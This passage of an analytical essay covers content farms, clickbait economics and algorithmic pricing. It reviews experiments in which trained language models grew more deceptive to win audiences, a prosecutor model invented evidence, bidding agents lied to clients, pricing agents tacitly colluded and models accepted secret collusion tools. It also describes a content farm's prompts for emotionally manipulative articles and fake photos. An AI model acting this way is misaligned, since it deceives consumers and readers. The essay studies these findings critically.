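Several features of the example hold more widely. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users are alike and tricks take effort, an item with more tricks has at least as much quality as an item with fewer. Users tolerate more tricks in better content, which may be why careful journalism also carries sensational headlines. For the linear model with identical users, they prove that the quality people consume always falls as tricks take more effort, and that engagement ranking matches quality ranking on this measure only when tricks take no effort. They also prove that if the baseline utility is above zero, users do worse under engagement ranking than under random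 choice.

When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, creators may have to aim at one group, and the smaller audience makes investing in quality less worthwhile. With enough sufficiently different groups, average quality can approach zero even when tricks take no effort. In some of these cases, a platform that ranked by quality would get more engagement than one that ranked by engagement, because it would have better content to recommend. How engagement ranking compares with random choice is also no longer fixed. With two groups, engagement ranking is better for users in some cases and worse in others.

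The evidence from real posts is weak. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated the top ten tweets in their personalized feeds and in their chronological ones. They measured tricks by how much anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of likes. The correlations between the two were all positive, as the theory predicts, but ranged from only 0.004 to 0.138. The smallest, for non-political tweets in the chronological feed, was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may have used the anger scale differently, which would weaken the correlations.

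A bigger problem is that favorites are a form of engagement. If anger attracts favorites, the two will rise together even when angry tweets are no better than calm ones. Many other emotions, including positive ones, also went with more favorites, so the pattern may reflect emotional writing in general more than creators trading quality for tricks.

Random recommendation wins so clearly because the baseline, the value to users of low-effort content, is assumed to be above zero. That may well be true of a quick photograph from a friend. But an untested recipe or an unchecked news report may be worth nothing or less, and when the baseline is zero or below, engagement ranking and random choice both leave users with zero utility. Content farms often publish material like this, so engagement ranking may not be "worse than random" in their markets.

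The model also assumes that both the platform and the user know what an item is worth before the user consumes it, so no user ends up worse off for consuming it. But someone who follows a recipe credited to an invented chef learns whether it is any good only after making it. The model therefore understates the harm in such cases, and the models of hidden fees are a better guide. It also has only one round, so a creator who annoys a user loses nothing later.

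### When volume itself does harm

An article can be free of tricks and still make other articles harder to find. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, build a model around this externality. A consumer who buys something of quality q at price p gets

utility = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here θ is how much the consumer cares about quality, D is the volume of AI-made content on the market, and η sets the scale. The last term represents "information pollution", the added difficulty of finding good content, and β measures how much it bothers people. Producers choose between human work, which can reach any quality but gets steadily more expensive as quality rises, and AI, which is cheap up to a fixed quality ceiling. "Non-convex" refers to the kink in costs at that ceiling.

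As AI production becomes cheaper, prices fall, but D grows and every buyer spends more effort searching. Zhang and Zhang conclude that once β passes a threshold, cheaper AI lowers total welfare even though it also lowers prices. People who care most about quality may leave the market, since the pollution term also reduces what they gain from human-made work. The proof is informal at the crucial step. Zhang and Zhang show how these buyers can lose, but they assert without calculating that this loss outweighs the gains elsewhere.

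In the paper's own baseline simulation, however, where AI costs 5 percent as much as human work, the share of consumers who buy something rises from 14.4 to 48.2 percent, and total welfare rises by 261 percent. Most of the new buyers could not previously afford anything. Welfare falls only in runs where people mind the pollution more and AI content grows past a certain point. Zhang and Zhang did not measure β in a real market. According to their table of settings, they chose its value to produce a curve in which welfare first rises and then falls, so the curve is no evidence that real markets behave this way. The model is useful for clarifying the question. Whether cheap content is a net gain depends on how much harder it makes searching, and a good filter could keep searching easy even if the volume were enormous.

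### When competition disciplines sellers

Competition works much better when buyers can see what they are getting, or at least notice when a seller is hiding it. Gabaix and Laibson find that if all customers are fully rational, every firm reveals its fees. Customers assume that a hidden fee is a high one, so the firm with the lowest fee gains by publishing it. The firm with the next lowest fee then has the same reason to publish, and so on until only the firm with the highest fee is left. This reasoning works less well for untested recipes, because anyone can write "tested in our kitchen" and readers cannot easily check it.

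In the 2017 model with a price floor, enough informed customers can end deception even if other buyers are uninformed, as long as the product is worth making. But the informed customers have to stay in the same market as everyone else. When Heidhues and colleagues add a better product, the informed customers switch to it while the uninformed keep buying the worse one, whose sellers no longer face pressure to be honest. Something similar may happen when experienced cooks abandon search results for a cookbook they trust.

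A recipe site has more reason to test its recipes when satisfied readers come back. Suppose a site makes a profit of 0.2 cents a visit on tested recipes and 0.5 cents on untested ones, which are cheaper to produce. Untested recipes disappoint readers, who never return, while readers of tested recipes return after each visit with probability r. Over time, a site with tested recipes earns an average of 0.2/(1 − r) cents per reader, which is more than 0.5 cents if r is above 0.6. A newsletter or a well-known cookery site might reach that rate. For a page that people find through a search engine and read only once, r is close to zero, so competition for that traffic favors untested recipes.

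Reputation can also discourage tricks when customers share what they know. Shiller pointed to trade associations that set standards and to online buyer reviews, which he saw as progress although sellers can manipulate them. As early as the eighteenth century, the Society for the Protection of Trade against Swindlers and Sharpers took complaints from customers. Shiller also thinks that most business people want to deserve a good reputation as well as have one. D’Qrill and Hendricks (2018), in *Phorced to phish*, challenge the phishing equilibrium more directly. They use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread according to their success, and find that under some conditions honest traders have an advantage over dishonest ones.

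Reputation restrains only those who would be hurt by losing it. The owner of a content farm can abandon a discredited site and cheaply open another, unless platforms or advertisers penalize the owner as well as the site. A good reputation can also be worth more to someone who plans to exploit it until it is gone. The rating agencies had spent almost a century earning investors' trust, and that trust made their inflated grades useful to the firms that wanted them. Similarly, the news sites that Brown Brothers Media bought already had readers.

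## What experiments with competing AI systems show

The theories of clickbait and hidden fees assume that sellers already know some tricks. Several research teams have tested whether AI systems learn tricks when they are judged only by their success with an audience, a client or a market. In some experiments, the systems came to mislead the people they were trying to persuade. In others, they kept prices high without agreeing to.

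### Training a model to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write messages that people would choose over a rival message, then checked whether the models had become less honest. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which Moloch, an ancient god who demanded sacrifices, stands for competition that pushes everyone into choices nobody wants.

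The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters. They wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions always told the model to stay faithful to the source.

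In training, a model wrote two messages about the same source. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members with short character biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read both messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked one. El and Zou compared two ways of learning from the result:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* throws away the losing message and trains the model to write more like the winner.
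- *Text feedback* does the same, but also trains the model to predict the audience's written thoughts, which may reveal why one message worked better.

The trained model then competed against its untrained version, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o measured harm by answering a yes-or-no question about each message. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Harm checked | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's harm rate, before and after | Llama's win rate | Llama's harm rate, before and after |
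|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 53.0% | 5.70%, 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08%, 6.41% |
| Populist language (elections) | 53.0% | 26.69%, 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02%, 24.97% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | 57.5% | 1.60%, 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98%, 1.37% |

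Harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two training methods and five checks for harm. Both exceptions involved Llama's disinformation on social media, which decreased with both training methods even though the trained versions won more often.

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but no single run produced both figures. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose 6.3 percent and its deceptive marketing rose 5.7 percent. With text feedback, the increases were 5.9 and 14.0 percent. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same run. The 6.3 percent increase in sales means that the trained model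 won 56.3 percent of choices between two pitches. The simulated shoppers had to pick one, so they didn't buy more overall.

The 14.0 percent rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o's inconsistency matters for a change this small, since it flagged 0.68 percent of the untrained Qwen's pitches in one run of the check and 0.98 percent in another. There is much stronger evidence that Qwen's social media disinformation rose. In all three runs of the check, the rate was below 1.8 percent before text feedback and between 4.6 and 4.9 percent after it.

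GPT-4o counted any number or quantitative claim missing from the source as disinformation. This caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, as 80 when the article reported at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere and miss an invented quotation. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 88 of 100 sampled messages, so it applied the questions fairly reliably, but this agreement doesn't show that the questions identify disinformation well.

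El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Sales misrepresentation and populist language rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Harm rose in 13 of the 20 comparisons this time. The audience's makeup evidently affects whether a model learns harmful behaviors and which ones it learns.

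It is also unclear how much the harmful messages contributed to the models' success. In the sales task, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, the largest proportional rise in that task, but improved its win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

El and Zou also tested the product descriptions on people. Participants saw pairs of descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent), close to its win rate with the simulated shoppers. This is decent evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, though it is weaker than the p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the statistical test treats the choices as independent when they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. The experiment also doesn't show that people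 preferred dishonest pitches. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6 percent, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, too few to explain most of the gain.

The experiment involved less competition than the title suggests. During training, the same model wrote both messages, and no rival adapted in response. The setup more closely resembles a content farm owner testing two headlines and keeping the one with more clicks.

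No independent team appears to have published a replication. The closest experiment, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), involves no competing model. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor in cases based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and tried to persuade a larger model playing a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented claims easier to recognize than in El and Zou's tasks. Almost all of its reward depended on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose over three rounds.

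With a stubborn juror who began with a 10 percent belief in guilt, the eight-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that belief by an average of 37 percentage points before training and 86 after. Its invented claims increased from about one per case to more than six. Wei and colleagues found that honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward neither required nor discouraged dishonesty. Some of the invention may not have been deliberate, because training also made the prosecutor worse at recognizing that its invented claims were false.

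This effect is much larger than any in *Moloch's Bargain*, perhaps because the training was more intensive and the juror was harder to persuade. It also suggests that a model can become less honest without a competitor, because its owner rewards persuasion. Competition may matter more afterwards, when an owner who notices the problem must decide whether fixing it is worth losing customers.

### Bidding for contracts

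In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built the Bidding Arena, a simulation in which AI agents compete directly for work. Each of its 50 scenarios has a client's request and private profiles listing two bidders' real abilities, costs and timelines. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, played the bidders. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' public statements, and the auditor, who compared those statements with the profiles.

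Deception was common even before any agent had a chance to learn that lying was rewarded. In single-round bidding, with instructions that neither allowed nor forbade deception, each model made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of its bids.

Each agent then reviewed a session, including its opponent's moves, drew a lesson from it and rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues call this "self-evolution", but it happened only once. The table averages their results for the six models when the instructions did not mention deception.

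| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of the conversation that was deceptive | 48% | 63% |

The win rate rose about sixfold, while the number of false claims rose by only about a tenth. The agents may have learned to lie more convincingly, but they had also seen a competing bid and could have used it to improve the honest parts of their own.

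Other results in the paper also make it hard to conclude that lying won contracts. In a version with several rounds of debate, Ying and colleagues explicitly permitted some agents to deceive. Permission increased the number of false claims in all seven pairings of models but did not improve the reported win rate in any of them. In another version, they told agents to prioritize truthfulness when revising their strategies, and Gemini won every contract. But according to the auditor, Gemini still made more than five false claims per session, so this is not a clean test of honesty.

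Ying and colleagues argue that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations than honest ones. They tried strategies from one scenario in nine others. Qwen won all nine with a strategy from deception-guided revision and 67 percent with one from honesty-guided revision, a difference of about three contracts. Before revision, the models had won only 11 to 22 percent.

They also call deception "evolutionarily stable". A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers using a different one cannot spread once most of the population has adopted it. Testing that would mean introducing a few honest bidders into a population of liars and letting the more successful bidders multiply. The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, with its 25 rounds of bankruptcy and replacement, comes closer to that process.

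The Bidding Arena shows that capable models often misrepresent themselves when the client cannot check their claims. It leaves out what happens after the bidding, so the client never discovers that the winner can't do the job, and nobody asks for a refund or warns other clients.

### How pricing programs avoid a price war

Pricing software is the best-studied case outside content. In a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of vendors had automated their prices. Economists worry that such programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without their owners discussing it, which they call *tacit collusion*.

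Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, demonstrated this with *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. In the main experiment, two sellers each chose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

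new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much weight the program gives to future profit. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest Q. It starts with no information about the market and interacts with the other program only through prices.

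Calvano and colleagues scored the programs' profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is what a monopolist controlling both sellers would earn. The programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning settings. In a representative case, the average was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, and both prices then climbed back to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program that cut first made less profit than if it had kept its price unchanged. The threat of retaliation therefore made the high price worth keeping, although the programs had made no agreement.

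A simplified example shows why this requires repeated interaction. Suppose two gas stations each earn $100 a day at a high price. One of them could undercut the other and earn $150 for a day, but both would then earn $60 a day from the next day on. Undercutting gains $50 once and loses $40 on every later day. If a station values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, keeping the high price pays when

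50 ≤ 40δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.56

If the stations competed only once, each would undercut the others because it would have no future profits to lose. Calvano and colleagues similarly found in their simulations that prices ended up close to the competitive level when programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, or when they gave little weight to future profits.

A misleading headline brings in clicks today whatever rival publishers do tomorrow, so a publisher can use clickbait without remembering their past behavior or fearing their response. Tacit collusion, by contrast, requires giving up a quick gain. Competition also has opposite effects in the two cases, since buyers pay more when pricing programs stop competing and readers see more tricks when publishers compete harder for attention.

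### Language models as price setters

Calvano's programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down with typical settings, far too long for a business to wait while its software tries random prices. Language models avoid this delay because they already have a general understanding of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market nearly identical to Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of price history and its own notes from the round before. The instructions told each agent to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or revealing that its competitor was a machine.

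The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. The first version repeated that profit was the main goal. The second encouraged experimenting and mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. The first led to substantially higher prices than the second and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either version without intending to raise prices across the market.

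Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause in the agents' written plans. Of more than 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected pricing, the researchers went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that writing about avoiding a price war can lead agents to raise prices, but they rarely did so unprompted, so it may explain only part of the original effect. The researchers' later tests, including some with GPT-5.2, also produced prices above the competitive level.

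Researchers disagree about how well this holds up in a messier market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments that varied how the sellers differed. Its agents were based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
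| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% or 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The Q-learning figure was 2 percent when the program had stopped learning and 8 percent when it could still adapt. Retaliation can explain most of the differences. An agent that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot punish a price cut, and an agent that ignores the future is not deterred by punishment. A difference in model size barely mattered, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion took longer to develop with each added seller, even though prices were highest with three sellers.

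Fish and colleagues report that collusive pricing also persists when firms use different kinds of agents, so variety among sellers does not always prevent it. But a market with five or more sellers who have different goals and unequal information looks considerably safer than the original two-agent experiments suggest.

All these programs acted separately, but AI agents can also conspire by explicit agreement. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered players in two games a secret channel to a partner or a secret hint, and told them the advantage was unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two refused, but often accepted when neutral wording replaced the warning. Explicit agreements leave messages for an investigator to find, whereas the only evidence of tacit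 collusion is prices.

### Evidence from real prices

The most relevant field study, by Assad and colleagues, examined gasoline stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record listed which stations had adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Keppo and colleagues note that profit margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations without a nearby competitor. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, they should have risen at those stations too.

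The pattern fits tacit collusion, but the study can't show what the software was doing. It might have learned to retaliate, as Calvano's programs did, or followed rules that a person wrote. Neighboring stations might also have bought it from the same supplier. Fish and colleagues also cite research by Adams and others in which markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. That could reflect weaker competition, better forecasting or something else about the companies that chose to adopt it.

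Pricing software may also help customers in some conditions. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that landlords' software makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts encourage cartel members to cheat by cutting prices when they expect high demand.

### From simulated markets to real ones

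Real markets often have more competitors than the experiments. Two or three sellers can watch and punish one another, so the pricing results apply best to places like a small town with two gas stations. Thousands of anonymous content farms could not sustain tacit collusion, and they have little reason to try. The persuasion results depend less on the number of competitors, since Wei and colleagues' prosecutor became dishonest with none. But neither that experiment nor El and Zou's includes new firms entering, successful tactics spreading between operators, or unsuccessful operators going broke. The two experiments show how one operator might arrive at a harmful tactic, but not whether that tactic would become dominant in a market.

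The simulated audiences also never see the results of their choices. A simulated shopper cannot open the box and find that the watch case isn't silicone, and GPT-4o does not see the work of the contractor it hired. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish a false claim. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to businesses that depend on repeat customers, but this is less of a problem for content farms, which have few returning readers.

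Using AI models both to judge the competition and to measure the harm can bias the results. In El and Zou's experiment, GPT-4o-mini chose the winners and the larger GPT-4o checked for deception, while in the Bidding Arena GPT-4o did both. Models from the same family may share preferences and miss the same problems. If both favor confident, specific language, the audience will reward it and the auditor may fail to flag some of it when it is deceptive. El and Zou also suggest that an AI audience may prefer text that resembles its own writing, in which case some of the training gain comes from style. Their human test reduces that concern for one model and one task. The pricing experiments avoid these problems because prices can be measured without a judge of honesty.

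If people let AI agents do their shopping, sellers would face a real AI audience and have a reason to train their pitches on the same kinds of models that read them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso on such a market, in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Their strategies reinforced each other and left consumers worse off, although they had made no agreement.

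## How a content farm turns cheap text into advertising money

In March 2026, DoubleVerify, a company that checks where online ads appear, published a content farm's AI prompts. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026) describes a network of more than 200 websites, which the researchers named AutoBait. Each site looked like an independent lifestyle blog, but they all carried the same AI-made articles and pictures. The operators, whom the researchers do not name, had left the prompts in the code that the sites sent to every visitor's browser.

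DoubleVerify sells a product that blocks such sites, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming. Investors have also sued the company over its claims about its ability to detect bots, according to the trade publication PPC Land. But the researchers printed AutoBait's prompts in full, so anyone can check that part of the report.

Suppose AutoBait's next article is a slideshow called "56 Skin Changes You Should Never Ignore". The title is invented, but the real prompt includes "A mole with a funny shape" as a sample headline.

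### Getting a web address with a past

A content farm first needs a website where it can publish the article. Many of AutoBait's addresses had hosted legitimate sites until their owners let the registration lapse, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*. One had links to a financial blogger who had died. The next owner of such an address inherits its history and some of its visitors. The registrar collects a fee and has little reason to ask what the new owner will publish.

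Brown Brothers Media, which filled established news sites with AI articles, bought sites that were still active. It announced that it had paid a six-figure sum for Silicon Canals, an 11-year-old Dutch site about startups. The notice on Silicon Canals said its editorial focus would continue uninterrupted. In *Expanding Our Network*, Justin Brown wrote that the company did not buy sites "to strip them for parts".

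A seller knows what the buyer promises but has little control after the sale. AV Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"* quotes Maggie Ortlieb, who founded the vegan magazine VegOut and ran it for about ten years, complaining that the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

A purchase like this can pay for itself quickly. If pages earn $5 per thousand views, an assumed rate, a site that cost $100,000 recovers its price after 20 million views. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reports an estimated ten million page views a month for Space Daily, another site the company bought. At that rate, the owner would recover $100,000 in two months, ignoring other costs. Cheap articles make an established site's name more valuable because the owner can publish far more of them under it. Harrison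 Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, found that the company bought more sites as it automated more of its publishing.

### Writing the prompt

AutoBait's article prompt is the same for every article except for the title, the length of the summary and the number of slides. Each slide gets a plain headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words. The operators told the model to ask a direct question, hint at danger or relief, and "inject real emotion (fear, anger, shock, relief)". They wanted the most shocking material in the first five to ten slides.

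The article prompt requires the model to make every slide different and to give readers something they haven't heard before, but it doesn't require accuracy. If doctors do not recognize 56 separate warning signs in skin, the model has to pad the list or make some up. The operators did ask for accuracy in a separate prompt for trivia quizzes, where a wrong answer would be easier to notice.

Whoever wrote the prompts was not especially careful. The trivia prompt requires 100 questions, each with a correct answer marked, but also requires exactly three marked answers in total. A content farm can keep using a prompt with mistakes like this as long as the resulting pages sell ads.

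### Making the pictures and publishing the page

The language model also writes a picture description for each slide, and an image model called FLUX 1.1 Pro generates the picture. If the slide is about a mole, the operators want a close-up that fills at least 60 percent of the picture's width. The image should look like a candid phone photo, slightly tilted and without studio lighting. Any person in it is by default a woman over 30 with messy hair and no makeup. In the quiz prompts, the operators explicitly require that the pictures not look AI-generated.

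These fake amateur photographs game readers' trust, because a reader may take the picture of the mole as evidence that somebody had one like it and photographed it. The company that supplies the image model is paid whether or not the article is true, and a single request for a picture of a mole looks harmless.

Images cost the operators four cents a slide, according to Nagornov and colleagues, so the images for a 56-slide article cost $2.24. Software can then publish the article with little or no human checking.

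Brown Brothers Media used to rely on human writers. Its founders moved from Australia to Vietnam, and AV Club reports that they hired gig writers there and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to produce cheap articles. Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. The reporters counted many thousands of AI articles a month across its sites.

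The company also invented authors for the articles. Space Daily credited some to "Dr. Katherine Chen", supposedly a former NASA engineer, and others to "Dr. James Whitfield", supposedly a researcher at the European Space Agency. The agency told Tangermann that it had no record of Whitfield working there. Brown Brothers Media admitted that some of its bylines and credentials were not real, called this wrong, and said it had stopped using such bylines in May 2026.

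### Finding readers

Most of Brown Brothers Media's readers seem to have come from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian found that its sites often filled the top of the "For You" tab in Google News with long, emotional headlines and many slight variations on one story. Someone scrolling through the tab sees a headline, a picture and the name of a publication that may once have deserved trust, but cannot see that the publication has changed owners.

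The company's own figures suggest that few of these people came back, and that the site therefore lost little by disappointing them. It claimed 50 million page views a month in 2025, and Brown later claimed more than 40 million readers a month. If both figures described the same month, the average reader would have opened about 1.25 pages.

Other farms pay for ads to bring in readers. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* (MFA means "made for advertising") describes operators whose ads for AI girlfriends lead people to pages full of other ads. One of the sites drew more than 800,000 visits in a month. Even people who leave at once have already loaded a lot of ads, and the operators can replace the girlfriend ads with completely different ones within hours.

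### Selling the ad space

When a reader opens the slide about the mole, a *supply-side platform* offers up to eight banner spaces for sale on the site owner's behalf, and a *demand-side platform* bids on behalf of advertisers. If the reader stays, new ads replace the old ones every few seconds.

| Who | What they can see | What earns them money |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Visits and ad income for each page | Every ad that sells |
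| Supply-side platform | The site's address, its ad spaces and their sales history | A share of each sale |
| Demand-side platform | The page's address, some details about the reader, the price | A share of what the advertiser spends |
| Advertising agency | Reports on ads shown, clicks and cost | A fee, often tied to the advertiser's budget |
| Verification company | Pages its software has scanned | A fee, usually tied to the number of ads it checks |
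| Advertiser | The agency's reports and its own sales | Customers who buy its product |

The advertiser usually chooses a type of person to reach, such as women over 50 who have been looking at running shoes, and leaves the choice of pages to software. An ad on AutoBait's page can reach that person at a low price. The ad appears on a real person's screen, so the sale looks like a success in the agency's report. Cheap ads may even make the whole campaign look more efficient.

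The amount each site receives is also too small to attract attention. If a company spreads $50,000 over 20,000 sites, the average is $2.50 per site. Nobody is likely to read 20,000 websites to check where the money went, and an AutoBait site would look like another lifestyle blog to anyone who glanced at the list.

Some operators choose site names that look legitimate at a glance. In January 2025, DoubleVerify reported on Synthetic Echo, an earlier network of more than 200 sites, mostly AI-generated, with addresses such as espn24.co.uk. Several ad-selling platforms and exchanges handled its ad space, and B&T, an Australian trade magazine, reports that leading brands were advertising there.

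The Association of National Advertisers estimates that about 15 percent of ad spending goes to made-for-advertising sites, according to PPC Land. That figure includes sites written by people, and it predates much of the recent growth in AI content.

Advertisers do not necessarily lose all of this money, since an ad for running shoes can sell shoes even beside a worthless article. But a reader is less likely to notice a banner that shares the page with seven others and disappears after a few seconds. Integral Ad Science, which competes with DoubleVerify and sells tools for avoiding clutter, found that ads on good-quality pages led to purchases or other desired actions at a 91 percent higher rate than ads on cluttered ones.

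### When an article pays for itself

An article breaks even when its ad income covers its cost:

break-even visits = cost of the article / income per visit

For a slideshow,

income per visit = slides opened × ads per slide × share of ad spaces sold × owner's income per ad

AutoBait's ad prices are not public. If a visitor opens 10 slides with eight ad spaces each, half of the spaces sell, and the owner receives 25 cents per thousand ads after fees, each visit brings in one cent. The $2.24 article would then break even at 224 visits.

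An article's revenue depends heavily on how many slides each visitor opens. A visitor who leaves after one slide is worth a tenth of a cent, so the article would need 2,240 such visits to earn $2.24. It would need only 40 visits from people who click through all 56 slides, since each of those is worth 5.6 cents. This may be why the operators put the most shocking slides first. Ads that refresh while a slide is open would reduce the number of visits needed.

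Paying for readers sharply raises the number of visits an article needs to break even. If each visit brings in one cent but the owner spends 0.8 cents to attract it, only 0.2 cents is left to cover the cost of the article, which now needs 1,120 visits. If attracting a visit costs more than one cent, the article loses money however many visits it gets. Free readers from Google or an old web address are worth a great deal to a farm, and farms that buy readers have a strong reason to crowd the page with ads.

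DoubleVerify calls income beyond the cost of producing a page "pure margin", but this overstates the operators' profit. The $2.24 leaves out what operators spend on text, web addresses, hosting and staff, and any income they lose when an ad company cuts them off.

The next table shows how many more topics become worth covering as articles get cheaper. It again assumes a flat $5 per thousand visits and compares three article costs: the $15 Demand Media paid a freelancer, AutoBait's $2.24, and the illustrative five cents for a text-only AI article. The visit numbers are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which a few topics are popular and many are obscure.

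| Number of topics | Visits to each article | Profit per article at $15 | At $2.24 | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | $235.00 | $247.76 | $249.95 |
| 100 | 5,000 | $10.00 | $22.76 | $24.95 |
| 1,000 | 500 | −$12.50 | $0.26 | $2.45 |
| 10,000 | 50 | −$14.75 | −$1.99 | $0.20 |

A farm that pays freelancers covers the 110 most popular topics, while one that pays five cents an article covers all 11,110. The second farm publishes 101 times as many articles but only doubles its visits and its income, which rises from $5,000 to $10,000. A fall in costs can therefore increase the number of pages on the web far more than the number of readers.

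The five-cent farm also doesn't need to predict which topics will be popular. Across all 11,110 topics, the average article gets 180 visits and earns 90 cents, so the owner can publish on all of them and still make money. At $2.24 per article, the same approach would lose an average of $1.34 on each one, so AutoBait's operators would have to choose their titles more carefully or earn more from each visitor.

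Starting a farm is also cheap. A reporter at 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for a news site that used ChatGPT to automatically rewrite other publications' work. At $5 per thousand views, the site would earn that back after about 73,000 views.

### Revising the product on YouTube

Outsiders rarely see how an owner responds to the numbers, but an investigation of political videos on YouTube gives an unusually good view. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, August 2026) reported on channels that used AI to make false stories about companies leaving Democratic-run states. One such video, which said the retailer Target had closed all its New York stores, had 90,000 views. YouTube removed several of the channels for spam.

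Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, then noticed about a dozen similar channels with real people on camera. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) traced them to Caleb Chan, a recent graduate whose companies hired actors to read scripts that appeared to be at least partly AI-written. One job advertisement offered $26 per video. Riddance thinks the companies used actors to avoid the labels that YouTube puts on AI content.

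This business doesn't require buying a web address, because YouTube finds the viewers, sells the ads and shares the income with the channel. The actors are given a script and paid a fee. One of them, Frank George, told Tani that he did not know who was paying him, only that he worked through a broker. He named the broker as Casgains, which is one of Chan's brands. Viewers saw "William", who appeared to be an independent commentator sitting at his kitchen table.

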